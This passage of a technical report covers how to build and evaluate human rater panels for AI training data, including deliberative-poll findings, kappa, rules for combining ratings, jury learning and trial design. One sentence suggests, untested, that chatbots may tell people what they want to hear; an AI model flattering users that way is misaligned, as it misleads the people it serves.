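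| Number of questions | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Tau was lower among the participants than among the controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. In 2022, about 38% of pairs swapped places among the participants and 35% among the controls. In 2023, the figures were about 34% and 31%. The controls had discussed nothing but reshuffled almost as much as the participants, because answers to survey questions are unstable.

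Goyal and colleagues read the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views. That is plausible, but tiredness after several sessions would also lower tau if it made people answer more carelessly. Mixing shows that people changed their answers, but a developer needs other evidence to judge whether they did so for good reasons.

The controls also show why a panel needs a comparison group. Answering the same questions twice, without discussion, made their opinions less spread out on nearly every question. A developer who had raters discuss a set of responses and then saw their scores bunch together might credit the discussion for a change that a second look would have produced anyway. Among the participants, opinions spread out on some questions and bunched together on others. This spread is measured across all participants, though, so it can widen while the gap between two camps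 narrows.

The researchers looked for causes in a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. It had no control group, but they could match transcripts from 116 small groups to the survey answers. A language model labelled each of 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive (0, 1 or 2) and scored it for novelty and for whether the speaker gave examples to support it. The labels are rough. Four graduate students also labelled 40 of the statements, and all four agreed on only 15, although the model was usually about as close to the consensus as a student was.

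Opinions in each group shifted in the direction of what its members said. If the average statement in one room was half a point more supportive than in another, opinion in that room rose by about 0.8 points more on a 0-to-10 scale. People who hadn't spoken on the topic shifted too, by about three-quarters as much. The link was stronger where speakers gave examples, but novel arguments made no measurable difference.

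Goyal and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of giving reasons. But Sunstein's argument pool also predicts it, since a group that hears mostly support becomes more supportive. Some people may have changed their minds after reading the briefing and before speaking, in which case their statements would reflect the shift rather than cause it. Either way, groups given balanced materials didn't all hear the same balance of arguments. A developer should check what raters said in each group as well as what they read beforehand.

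### Objections to the deliberative polls

Much of this evidence comes from Stanford researchers who developed deliberative polling or the platform that hosts it. Hewitt and colleagues provide a partial check, since they relied on data from the same laboratory. They reanalysed four American polls and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This supports the direction of the earlier finding. The effect is about a third of the size, as one would expect when many of the proposals, such as rules for chatbots, hardly divide the parties.

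People who give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may be unusually open to persuasion. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, reply that participants and controls had nearly identical views beforehand of people who strongly disagreed with them, including whether such people had good reasons. The two groups also did equally well on five of seven questions about politics.

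The control group started out 0.33 points more conservative than the participants on a 10-point scale of policy views, and the share of its members with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. These differences can't easily explain why participants changed over a single weekend while the controls did not. They matter more for claims about what happened a year later.

Ten months after the event, most of the change in participants' views had disappeared. On the same 10-point scale, where higher means more conservative, their average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. Their average on the economy rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views roughly disappeared, and the warmer feelings towards the other party faded too.

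Fishkin and colleagues nevertheless found a large difference in voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among the participants and by 4 among the controls. They ruled out uneven dropout as the cause. They also built a model that predicted the controls' voting intentions from their answers a year earlier, then applied it to the participants. Its predictions were accurate except for people slightly left of centre, who were more likely to favour Biden than the model predicted. To explain this, they propose a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and felt that their opinions were worth hearing.

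The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The part of the effect traceable to changes of opinion during the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 5 among people near the middle. The rest of the difference between the groups remains largely unexplained.

They also reply that fading doesn't matter if the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This holds for a panel that advises on a rule. It is less convincing for training data, because a model trained on second-round ratings keeps reflecting a view that the raters may abandon within months.

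The weekend combined briefing, experts, moderated discussion and three days with people from the other party, so its results don't show which part worked. Fishkin and colleagues answer that in experiments that separated information from discussion, information alone changed few minds, and that it can even make partisans hold their views more firmly. The second claim doesn't fit well with the evidence from rating tasks, since shared links brought liberal and conservative raters closer in Resnick's study. Fishkin and colleagues also say they wanted to learn what people would think under good conditions, which include all the parts. That is a fair defence of the poll, but it doesn't help a developer who can afford only one part decide which to use.

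Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence about a cheaper substitute, a one-to-one discussion of policies with a chatbot that lasted about ten minutes. Average opinions shifted in similar directions to those in the polls, but the gap between the parties didn't narrow (it changed by +0.03 points, well within chance). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the control group. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear. Another possibility is that people soften towards opponents mainly by meeting some of them.

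### From policies to model responses

No group in these experiments discussed a model's output and then rated it. Hewitt and colleagues asked people how accurate, compelling and enjoyable a chatbot's responses were, but each person had talked to the chatbot alone. The groups in Meta's forums came closest, but they discussed how chatbots should behave in general.

Some disagreements are easier to settle because raters can check them against the text. A rater who favours gun control and one who opposes it can agree on whether a paragraph mentions the right to self-defence without changing their minds about the policy. The aim is for both to judge the response by the same standard. If their views on gun control converged, the panel would be less useful because it would no longer represent both camps.

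When discussion changes raters' politics, it becomes harder to measure the gap between camps. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters in the gun rights camp come to favour stricter controls, and they are also the ones who now like the response. If the developer sorts raters by their new positions, those 20 leave the camp, its score falls and the gap looks wider, although nobody has become more hostile to the response. The developer should therefore keep raters in the camps they belonged to before the discussion.

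Group size also affects whether random assignment produces mixed groups. America in One Room could assign people at random because a group of 13 drawn from two equal camps almost never has members from only one camp. A group of four does 12.5% of the time, and a group of three 25% of the time. If one camp makes up 70% of the pool, about a quarter of random groups of four have members from only one camp. Small groups of raters therefore need to be mixed deliberately, or some will be one-sided like the groups in the Colorado experiment.

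Ten minutes of text chat about one response is also a much weaker treatment than a weekend of meals and meetings. A developer shouldn't expect it to make raters like the other party more, or to move the camps as far as the participants moved in Dallas. The chat might still expose a rater to an objection that nobody in her own camp would have raised, which may be enough to bring scores together when raters disagree about what the response says. The polls give much less reason to expect convergence when raters want different things from the model, and any gap that remains after a fair discussion is worth keeping in the data.

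## Interpreting and combining ratings that disagree

Some disagreement will remain after briefing and discussion. If six of ten raters accept a response and four reject it, the four may have skimmed it, read the prompt differently, spotted an error or wanted something else from the model. A developer should replace careless ratings but keep those that reflect a different view, so it needs to find out why raters disagree before combining their ratings into a label.

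### Six sources of disagreement

| Source | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater fails items with obvious answers, or gives reasons that don't fit the text | Replace the ratings |
| Unclear instruction | Written reasons appeal to different criteria | Rewrite the instruction and rate again |
| Ambiguous item | Written reasons describe different readings of the prompt | Add context, or record that both ratings are reasonable |
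| Missing knowledge | Ratings change when raters see evidence, and specialists agree with one another | Supply the evidence or use specialists |
| Differing values | Raters repeat their own answers, and camps differ | Keep both views and choose a rule for combining them |
| No settled preference | Raters contradict their own earlier answers, with no pattern by camp | Give the ratings less weight, or record a tie |

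How much disagreement to expect depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that runs from things anyone can count, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether language is sexist. If two raters count a name differently, at least one has made a mistake, but two careful raters may still disagree about whether language is sexist.

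Repeat ratings show how stable raters' answers are. Suppose raters judge the same pairs of outputs twice, a week apart, and match one another's answers 68% of the time. If they match their own first answers only 70% of the time, nearly all the disagreement comes from instability, whereas a 95% match means that the raters have stable differences. The comparison doesn't show whether those differences come from values, knowledge or the way they read the instructions.

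Written reasons can help with that, but they are hard to classify. Three members of Zhang and colleagues' team independently sorted the causes of disagreement on 50 items from each of two datasets, and they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The team traced disagreement to length in 38% of the MultiPref items and 44% of the HelpSteer2 items, to an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%, and to errors in 14% and 24%, though an item could have several causes. Their list has no category for raters without a settled preference, because such raters can't be identified from an item's text.

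A gap between camps is evidence of differing values, but it can have other causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts sources of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the annotator, and points out that they can interact. Most people in one group may read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people in another, so the camps can differ without disagreeing about values. Gaps can also arise by chance. If six of ten raters accept a response and each camp has five members, chance alone will put five of those six in the same camp on about one item in 21. A developer should therefore look for a pattern across many items on the same issue.

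Reading behaviour can help to separate careless ratings from difficult ones. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three raters judge each of 1,000 items, with the text blurred so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters went back to a part they had already read in 54% of cases, and those who re-read responses tended to agree more with the others. Agreement was lower when raters read for longer or followed longer paths between the prompt and the responses. A slow rating therefore more likely reflects a hard choice than carelessness. A very fast one may be careless, but a rater can also sensibly stop reading when one response is plainly bad.

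### When the form forces a choice

Some disagreement comes from the rating form. Suppose ten raters must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response is condescending. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and four think both are. If the last four all pick "yes", the panel votes 8 to 2 that the response is condescending. If they all pick "no", the panel votes 6 to 4 that it isn't.

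Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express this as a formula:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who would endorse each set of answers ("yes", "no" or both) after reading carefully. E describes the mistakes they make, F describes how they pick one answer when they think several are reasonable, and O is the distribution of answers the developer sees. Different combinations of views, mistakes and ways of choosing can produce the same O.

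When an item has more than one reasonable answer, a simple solution is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. This matters when developers use human ratings to choose an automated judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic text. The model they chose using the usual checks performed 34% worse than the one they chose after accounting for items with more than one reasonable answer.

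### Measuring agreement

The kappa figures earlier in the report correct for the agreement that would occur by chance. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 responses.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
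| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two raters who each accept 90 of 100 responses can agree on 84 of them and still agree little more than they would by chance. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both accept 81% of responses and both reject 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If the raters had instead accepted 42 responses together and rejected 42 together, they would still agree on 84, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

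*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models, rather than people, as judges. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful, but they would have agreed 74.7% of the time by chance, so their kappa was only 0.38.

A low kappa doesn't always mean poor raters. When nearly every response is acceptable, a few disputed rejections determine kappa, so a developer should publish the raw agreement as well. Kraus and Kroll recommend Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, when different raters see different items, as they do on most large panels. For scales such as 1 to 5, a weighted kappa treats a gap of four points as more serious than a gap of one.

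Like the overall agreement figures in the previous section, a coefficient for the whole panel can't show whether disagreement follows the camps. Suppose a panel has five raters from each of two camps, and six of the ten accept the response on each of two items. On the partisan item, all five members of the first camp accept it and only one member of the second does. On the mixed item, three members of each camp accept it. On both items, 21 of the 45 pairs of raters agree. But on the partisan item, 80% of pairs within a camp agree, compared with 20% of pairs across camps. On the mixed item, the figures are 40% and 52%.

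### Adding context or holding a discussion

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a procedure that matches the remedy to the kind of uncertainty. Each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The average width of the ranges measures the item's ambiguity. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same width would.

When raters mark ranges on a scale from 0 to 1, two who mark 0.1–0.9 and 0.2–0.8 are both unsure, which suggests that the item is ambiguous, but their ranges mostly overlap. Two who mark 0.1–0.2 and 0.7–0.8 are both confident and disagree. Highly ambiguous items get more context. Items with high disagreement go to a small group, which discusses them and writes a guideline for future raters.

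The researchers had raters score 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. The added context was an example sentence for each word, or the earlier comment that each comment replied to. Groups of two or three people wrote the guidelines, and new raters then judged the items with either the context or the guidelines.

| Change compared with no intervention | Word similarity | Toxicity |
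|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth of items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The reductions in the first two rows were statistically significant, and the increases in the last row were not. But a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them. This tendency probably doesn't fully explain the reductions, since guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones.

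Chen and Zhang then simulated the full procedure, which added context or guidelines only for the most uncertain items. Average ambiguity and disagreement across all items fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Giving everyone the guidelines for every item had no significant effect on either. Some of the guidelines were narrow and others were vague, such as the guideline that "demeaning or condescending statements" are likely to be toxic. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made raters less certain, perhaps because the raters had more kinds of similarity to consider.

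For model responses, the missing context might be the earlier conversation or the user's purpose. It makes sense to show raters this context if the model had it too. If the model saw only an ambiguous prompt, raters should judge how well it handled the ambiguity, for example, whether it asked the user what they meant.

Adding a rule to the guidelines fixes the instructions when raters disagree because "toxic" has no clear definition. But if they disagree about what people should be allowed to say, a new rule makes their ratings agree by requiring one side to apply the other's standard. A developer can let discussion groups mark these items "irresolvable" so that nobody has to invent such a rule.

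### Ratings without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences before asking how to combine them. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

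One scheme divides ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording can change it. A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task. A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

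To look for unstable ratings, the researchers searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. On a 100-point scale, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. On different occasions, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model offers to help. Another person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems.

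The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges inconsistently. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% measurement artefacts and 2% genuine preferences. These percentages don't apply to ratings in general, because the sample includes only inconsistent ones and consistency is the main sign of a genuine preference. Scores on a 100-point scale can also depend on what else a rater has just seen. A rater might give a greeting 50 on its own and 100 beside a rude reply.

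When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the panel more lenient.

Another explanation is that raters who score most prompts near 100 have much less room to contradict themselves than those who use the middle of the scale. If so, removing inconsistent raters would remove many people with a milder view of harm, whether or not their view was genuine. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting ratings this way produces a better reward model.

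They also accept that an unstable choice can be informative. If someone picks the same response 75% of the time, she has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Variation that follows irrelevant features, such as wording or the order of the responses, is more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit those features.

Repeat ratings can't detect when raters interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent and still disagree with the other. Asking raters to explain the criterion in their own words before they start would expose the difference.

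### The case for keeping variation

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue instead that preserving "human label variation" should be a goal in itself, because it reflects the range of human values that models are meant to serve. They use the term for legitimate disagreement that comes from ambiguity or different perspectives, as distinct from errors such as misreading the instructions. Developers at first discarded this variation as noise, and some later used it to improve their models.

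The argument that raters' disagreements reflect stable values relies partly on Zhang and colleagues' finding that plain errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements. That finding doesn't show that the rest reflect stable values, and the evidence on inconsistent ratings also weakens the argument.

It doesn't justify dropping dissenters, though, because a rater in the majority may also have no settled preference and have guessed the popular answer. Both papers favor removing errors and keeping genuine differences. They differ on what to assume about an unchecked rating, and most ratings go unchecked because developers rarely ask the same person twice.

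The safest default is to store every rating and have each rater judge a few items twice. On the 300-person panel described earlier, where each rater judges 40 items, two repeats per person would yield 600 repeated judgements. These can show how stable ratings are across the panel, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and more roughly for each type of item, though two repeats reveal almost nothing about any one rater. The developer can then give less weight to types of item on which people often contradict themselves, without excluding anyone for an unusual opinion.

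### Rules for combining ratings

After removing careless ratings and fixing unclear instructions, a developer still has to combine the remaining ratings. The rules below give different results for the partisan and mixed items.

| Rule | Partisan item | Mixed item |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept | Accept |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest camp score | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Full distribution, whole panel | 60% accept, 40% reject | 60% accept, 40% reject |
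| Full distribution, by camp | 100% and 20% accept | 60% and 60% accept |
| Jury with 4 seats for the first camp and 8 for the second | 0.47, reject | 0.60, accept |

Researchers who apply voting theory to AI have argued that choosing a rule for combining ratings partly means choosing whose approval counts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that when several responses to a prompt are acceptable, it isn't clear what a combined preference measures. The panel's favourite may be only slightly ahead of another response that everyone would have been happy with.

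**Majority vote** suits factual items that raters are qualified to judge. But it records a 6–4 split the same way as a unanimous vote, so a reward model trained on it learns to predict the panel's preference with too much confidence. When the model is trained on every individual vote, the best-fitting reward gap between two responses that split raters 6 to 4 is 0.41, as in the sycophancy example. When it is trained on only the majority label, the gap keeps growing, limited only by the other items and the length of training.

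Zhang and colleagues found that, on MultiPref pairs most raters had called a tie, a reward model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for a model trained on every vote.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar problem in hate speech classifiers, which became overconfident on the posts that people disagreed about most. It suggests that reward models may have the same fault, but its evidence covers only one dataset and one type of model. It also warns that a 2–1 split may mean only that one person misread the post.

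With an even number of raters, the result can depend on how the developer breaks ties. Two experts judged each pair in MultiPref on a five-point scale, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that they disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two crowdworkers also rated each pair, and their ratings put six models in the same order as the experts' ratings. But with ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the order. A developer comparing a few very different models can worry less about how to break ties than one comparing many similar models.

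**The mean** reflects how strongly raters feel but hides disagreement. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 1, 5 and 5, so a reward model trained on the mean learns the same reward for a response that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the panel loves and half hates. The mean also gives more influence to raters who use the ends of the scale.

**The lowest camp score** is the approval rate in the camp that likes the response least. Unlike maximum equal approval, it doesn't require the camps' scores to be close. It suits contested items where a developer wants both sides to accept the response. A developer could train a reward model for each camp and use the lower of the two predictions. Xu and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that likewise optimizes for the worst-served group instead of the average.

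The rule for combining scores can strongly affect the trained model. Suppose a developer converts each score into a reward by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. The partisan and mixed responses both earn 0.41 if the developer uses the mean. If the developer uses the lowest camp score instead, the mixed response still earns 0.41 but the partisan response earns −1.39. In the idealised training described at the start, with β = 1, the lowest-score rule would lead a model that was equally likely to write either response before training to write the mixed one six times as often as the partisan one.

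The lowest score also tends to come out too low when samples are small. If 60% of each camp would accept a response and the developer asks five people from each, the lower of the two scores will average about 0.48. With 50 people from each camp, it will average about 0.56. The rule therefore works better on scores pooled across similar responses than on ten ratings of one response. It also comes close to giving each camp a veto, because members can block a response by rating it lower than they think it deserves.

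**The full distribution** keeps the share of raters who gave each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calls these shares "soft labels". Unless the developer also records the shares for each camp, they can't use them to tell the partisan items from the mixed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward model that learn a distribution of ratings. The first predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so it can give a dull response and a divisive one the same average but different spreads. The second predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 and flags a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The researchers measured how well models identified items that strongly divided raters, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49. The mean-and-variance model scored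 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the second model scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

Those scores are better than guessing but too low to trust on any single item. The mean-and-variance model predicted which response people preferred about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. A developer who has the predicted distribution of ratings still has to decide whether to reward a high average rating, penalise disagreement or have the language model ask the user what they want.

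Distributions can also improve test sets. Zhang and colleagues used their second model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model scores other models' responses. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the automated judge always preferred the response that complied. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Reporting the results on these prompts separately would retain evidence about how models handle them.

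### Jury learning

Taking the mean or a majority gives most influence to whichever group supplied the most ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose that balance openly. Their method predicts how each individual rater would judge a new item and then combines the predictions of a chosen jury. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns from the text of each item, each rater's past ratings and the groups to which the rater belongs.
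2. The developer sets the make-up of the jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives.
3. For a new item, the software draws many juries that fit this description and predicts each member's score.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Taking the median across juries limits the effect of a few bad predictions. If three juries average 1.2, 1.4 and 2.9, the verdict is 1.4. The software can also report how often juries with the same make-up would have decided differently, and find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

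The researchers trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the panel behind the dataset, and this changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one score for everyone.

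The 14% is evidence that composition matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. An average error of 0.62 on a five-step scale is large enough that the model could get many individual votes wrong. Taking a median won't help if the model misjudges a whole group, such as when few of its members have rated anything similar. The method helps a developer make better use of past ratings, but it doesn't give the people concerned a say, because no actual person has considered the new item.

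Gordon and colleagues worked on classifying comments, but a predicted jury's verdict could also serve as a reward. The developer could change the balance between camps without collecting new ratings, and could use different juries for different subjects. To do this, the developer would need each rater's identity code and group membership, and enough ratings from each person to learn how that person rates. Everyone in the toxicity dataset had rated at least 20 comments.

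### Correcting for rater bias

A developer may know that raters favour a trait that shouldn't count, such as length. The method of Ferrara and colleagues, described in the section on confidentiality, estimates how strongly each rater favours the trait and allows for this in training by giving more weight to choices that are surprising given that bias. Suppose a rater's bias towards long responses is θ = 1. At the start of training, her choice of a long response over a short one has a weight of 0.27, and the opposite choice has a weight of 0.73. If both responses are long, or if she has no bias, the weight is 0.5.

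The trained model therefore learns less from choices that bias could explain. The developer has to name each trait to correct for in advance, and correcting for one leaves others in place. In the experiment with first names, correcting for gender or ethnicity alone removed only part of that bias and left the other in the model.

Because the ratings can't reveal a bias that all raters share, the developer also has to decide how often the trait should appear. Ferrara and colleagues suggest either keeping the rate the model had before training or setting a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. They describe this as a normative decision.

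For the same reason, the correction is risky on contested items. If one camp prefers responses that decline to take a side on abortion, a developer could treat neutrality as the trait to correct for. The mathematics would work as well as it does for length, but the developer would be removing a political view from the ratings. The correction should cover only traits that both camps agree are irrelevant to the quality of a response.

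### What to report

Readers can't judge a combined label without knowing who gave the ratings and what the combination hid. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers of major models had almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. A useful report on the partisan item, if it were about gun control, might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
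|---|---|
| Panel composition | Ten US adults from an opt-in platform, five from each camp on gun control; one careless rater replaced |
| First round | 4 of 5 accept in the first camp, 2 of 5 in the second |
| Second round | 5 of 5 and 1 of 5, after a briefing and ten minutes of discussion |
| Disagreement by camp | 80% of pairs within a camp agree, 20% of pairs across camps |
| Combined result | Lowest camp score of 0.2; the majority would have accepted |
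| Minority reasons | Three of the four who rejected it said it left out the case for self-defence; one found it too long |

In this example, the discussion widened the gap between the camps from 40 to 80 percentage points while overall approval stayed at 60%. A report with only the final majority would not show that effect. For a large dataset, a developer can publish these figures for each issue and provide the individual ratings in a file.

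The minority's reasons can be more useful than its votes. If three people say a response left out the case for self-defence, the developer can add it and test the new response. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting judges' opinions, which later courts can consult. The comparison suits rater panels because a developer often has to settle on a single label but may want to revisit it when the guidelines change.

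Individual ratings are most useful when each rater is identified by a code. *Whose Gold?* couldn't use HelpSteer2 to compare groups of raters, partly because the dataset doesn't identify who gave each score. If the ratings include each rater's code and camp, other researchers could combine them using a different rule and see which conclusions change. The precautions for rater privacy still apply, especially to written reasons, which a developer may need to paraphrase.

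## Testing whether the panel design works

If a developer briefs raters, lets them talk and then finds that they agree more, it can't tell which step made the difference or whether the labels improved. The best way to find out is a randomised trial that compares several versions of the panel side by side. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that separately varied briefing, discussion and confidentiality among people rating AI outputs.

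### Eight versions of one panel

Using or leaving out each of three measures gives eight versions of a panel. All raters first judge the same items alone and in private. The developer then randomly assigns the raters within each camp to the eight versions, and everyone judges the items again.

| Measure | With it, raters | Without it, raters |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Read a page setting out both sides' cases | Read a page of the same length on an unrelated subject |
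| Discussion | Spend 40 minutes on disputed items in groups of four, two from each camp | Spend 40 minutes rereading those items and writing down their reasons alone |
| Confidentiality | Know that no other rater will see their second rating | Know that three other raters will see it next to their name |

In every version, raters give their second rating before they see anyone else's. Otherwise, they might change their minds because of what they learned from the other ratings, and the trial couldn't isolate the effect of having an audience.

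The tasks in the last column take as long as the measures they replace, which controls for the effect of a second look. Jang and colleagues used similar controls with simulated panellists. In their main model, asking the same question again changed 16% of answers. In five of their six models, panellists who saw only their own earlier remarks ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as those who debated.

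Wali and Tayyab gave some simulated participants articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of a political briefing. Among participants simulated by GPT-5.1, hostility to the other party fell by 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a rise of 0.50 after the political briefing. People's answers may be more stable than models' answers, though those of the control groups in Meta's polls weren't very stable either.

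### Four outcomes to fix in advance

The developer should write down what it will measure, and how, before it sees any results.

**Accuracy on items with known answers.** Experts check some items beforehand, and the analysis counts both the mistakes the panel design corrects and the new ones it introduces. The correct answers should include as many approvals as rejections. Otherwise, a design that only makes raters harsher could look like an improvement.

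**The gap between camps.** Each rater is counted in the camp they belonged to at the start. A smaller gap is good if it comes from raters correcting their misreadings of the responses, but it may be bad if one side has stopped saying what it thinks. If the gap narrows only when other raters will see the ratings, social pressure is the likely cause.

**Stability.** Raters judge some of the items again a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) similarly gave people the same moral scenarios several times and compared the stability of their answers with their response times. After a discussion, raters may simply remember what the group concluded, so the later session should also include new items of the same kind.

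**Prediction of what users later prefer.** Users who had no part in the panel try both responses and choose one. Suppose two versions of the panel label the same 200 pairs and differ on 30 of them. If users agree with the first version on 20 of those 30, it predicts their choices five percentage points better across all 200 pairs, but a 20 to 10 split could still be due to chance. This test works poorly on factual items, because users can also prefer a response that is confident but wrong.

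Testing three measures on four outcomes means running 12 tests. If none of the measures works and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing one main outcome for each measure reduces this to 14%. The developer should also decide what to do if the outcomes conflict. If discussion improves accuracy but widens the gap between camps, for example, the developer might use it only for factual items.

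### The closest existing studies

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) has much of the right design, but its raters are AI agents. In one study, groups of three agents estimated quantities from 14 pictures, first alone, then as a group, then alone again. In a separate condition, agents saw the other two members' estimates and revised their own without discussion. That condition is worth adding to a trial with people because it separates the effect of hearing other members' reasons from the effect of seeing their estimates.

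In a second study, agents rated 100 papers, and the researchers compared the ratings with human experts' verdicts. The agents' private ratings were more accurate after discussion than before. This is encouraging for items that experts can settle, but it doesn't show how people from opposing camps would behave.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), six people rated each AI-written summary of public opinion on how representative, informative and neutral it was, and on whether they approved of it as a basis for policy. Every rater first wrote down their own opinion on the question, so the study can't show whether this step changed the ratings. A developer could test this by having a random half of the raters skip the step.

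### How many raters a trial needs

A panel's approval rate will usually differ from the true rate by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of raters. When p is near 50%, the standard error is about 0.22 with 5 raters, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Five raters drawn at random from an evenly divided public will split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 about 38% of the time, so a lopsided vote on a small panel is weak evidence that the public is not evenly divided.

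A trial needs many more raters to estimate changes in the gap between camps, because the calculation uses four approval rates, one for each camp with and without the measure. If each rate comes from 100 raters, the margin of error on the change for a single response is about 20 percentage points.

Discussion also makes ratings less informative, because people who have talked to one another tend to give similar answers. The design effect measures this loss:

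design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between the ratings of two members of the same group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 600 people give about as much precision as 316 independent raters, and the margin of error on an approval rate grows from 4.0 to 5.5 points. With groups of four, the same correlation leaves the equivalent of about 462 independent raters, but a correlation of 0.3 raises the design effect to 1.9 again. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but a pilot can provide an estimate. The analysis also has to allow for the groups, because software that treats 600 discussants as independent will make chance differences look significant.

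### More items or more raters per item

Recent studies differ on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings of each item. Most examine how many ratings it takes to show that one model matches human judgements better than another.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated ratings. When models were scored by their average distance from the human ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. When they were scored by the number of items on which each came closer to the human ratings, more items and fewer raters per item worked better. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for every dataset they tested, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. That total is for whichever measure needed the fewest ratings, so it doesn't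 contradict the 2024 result.

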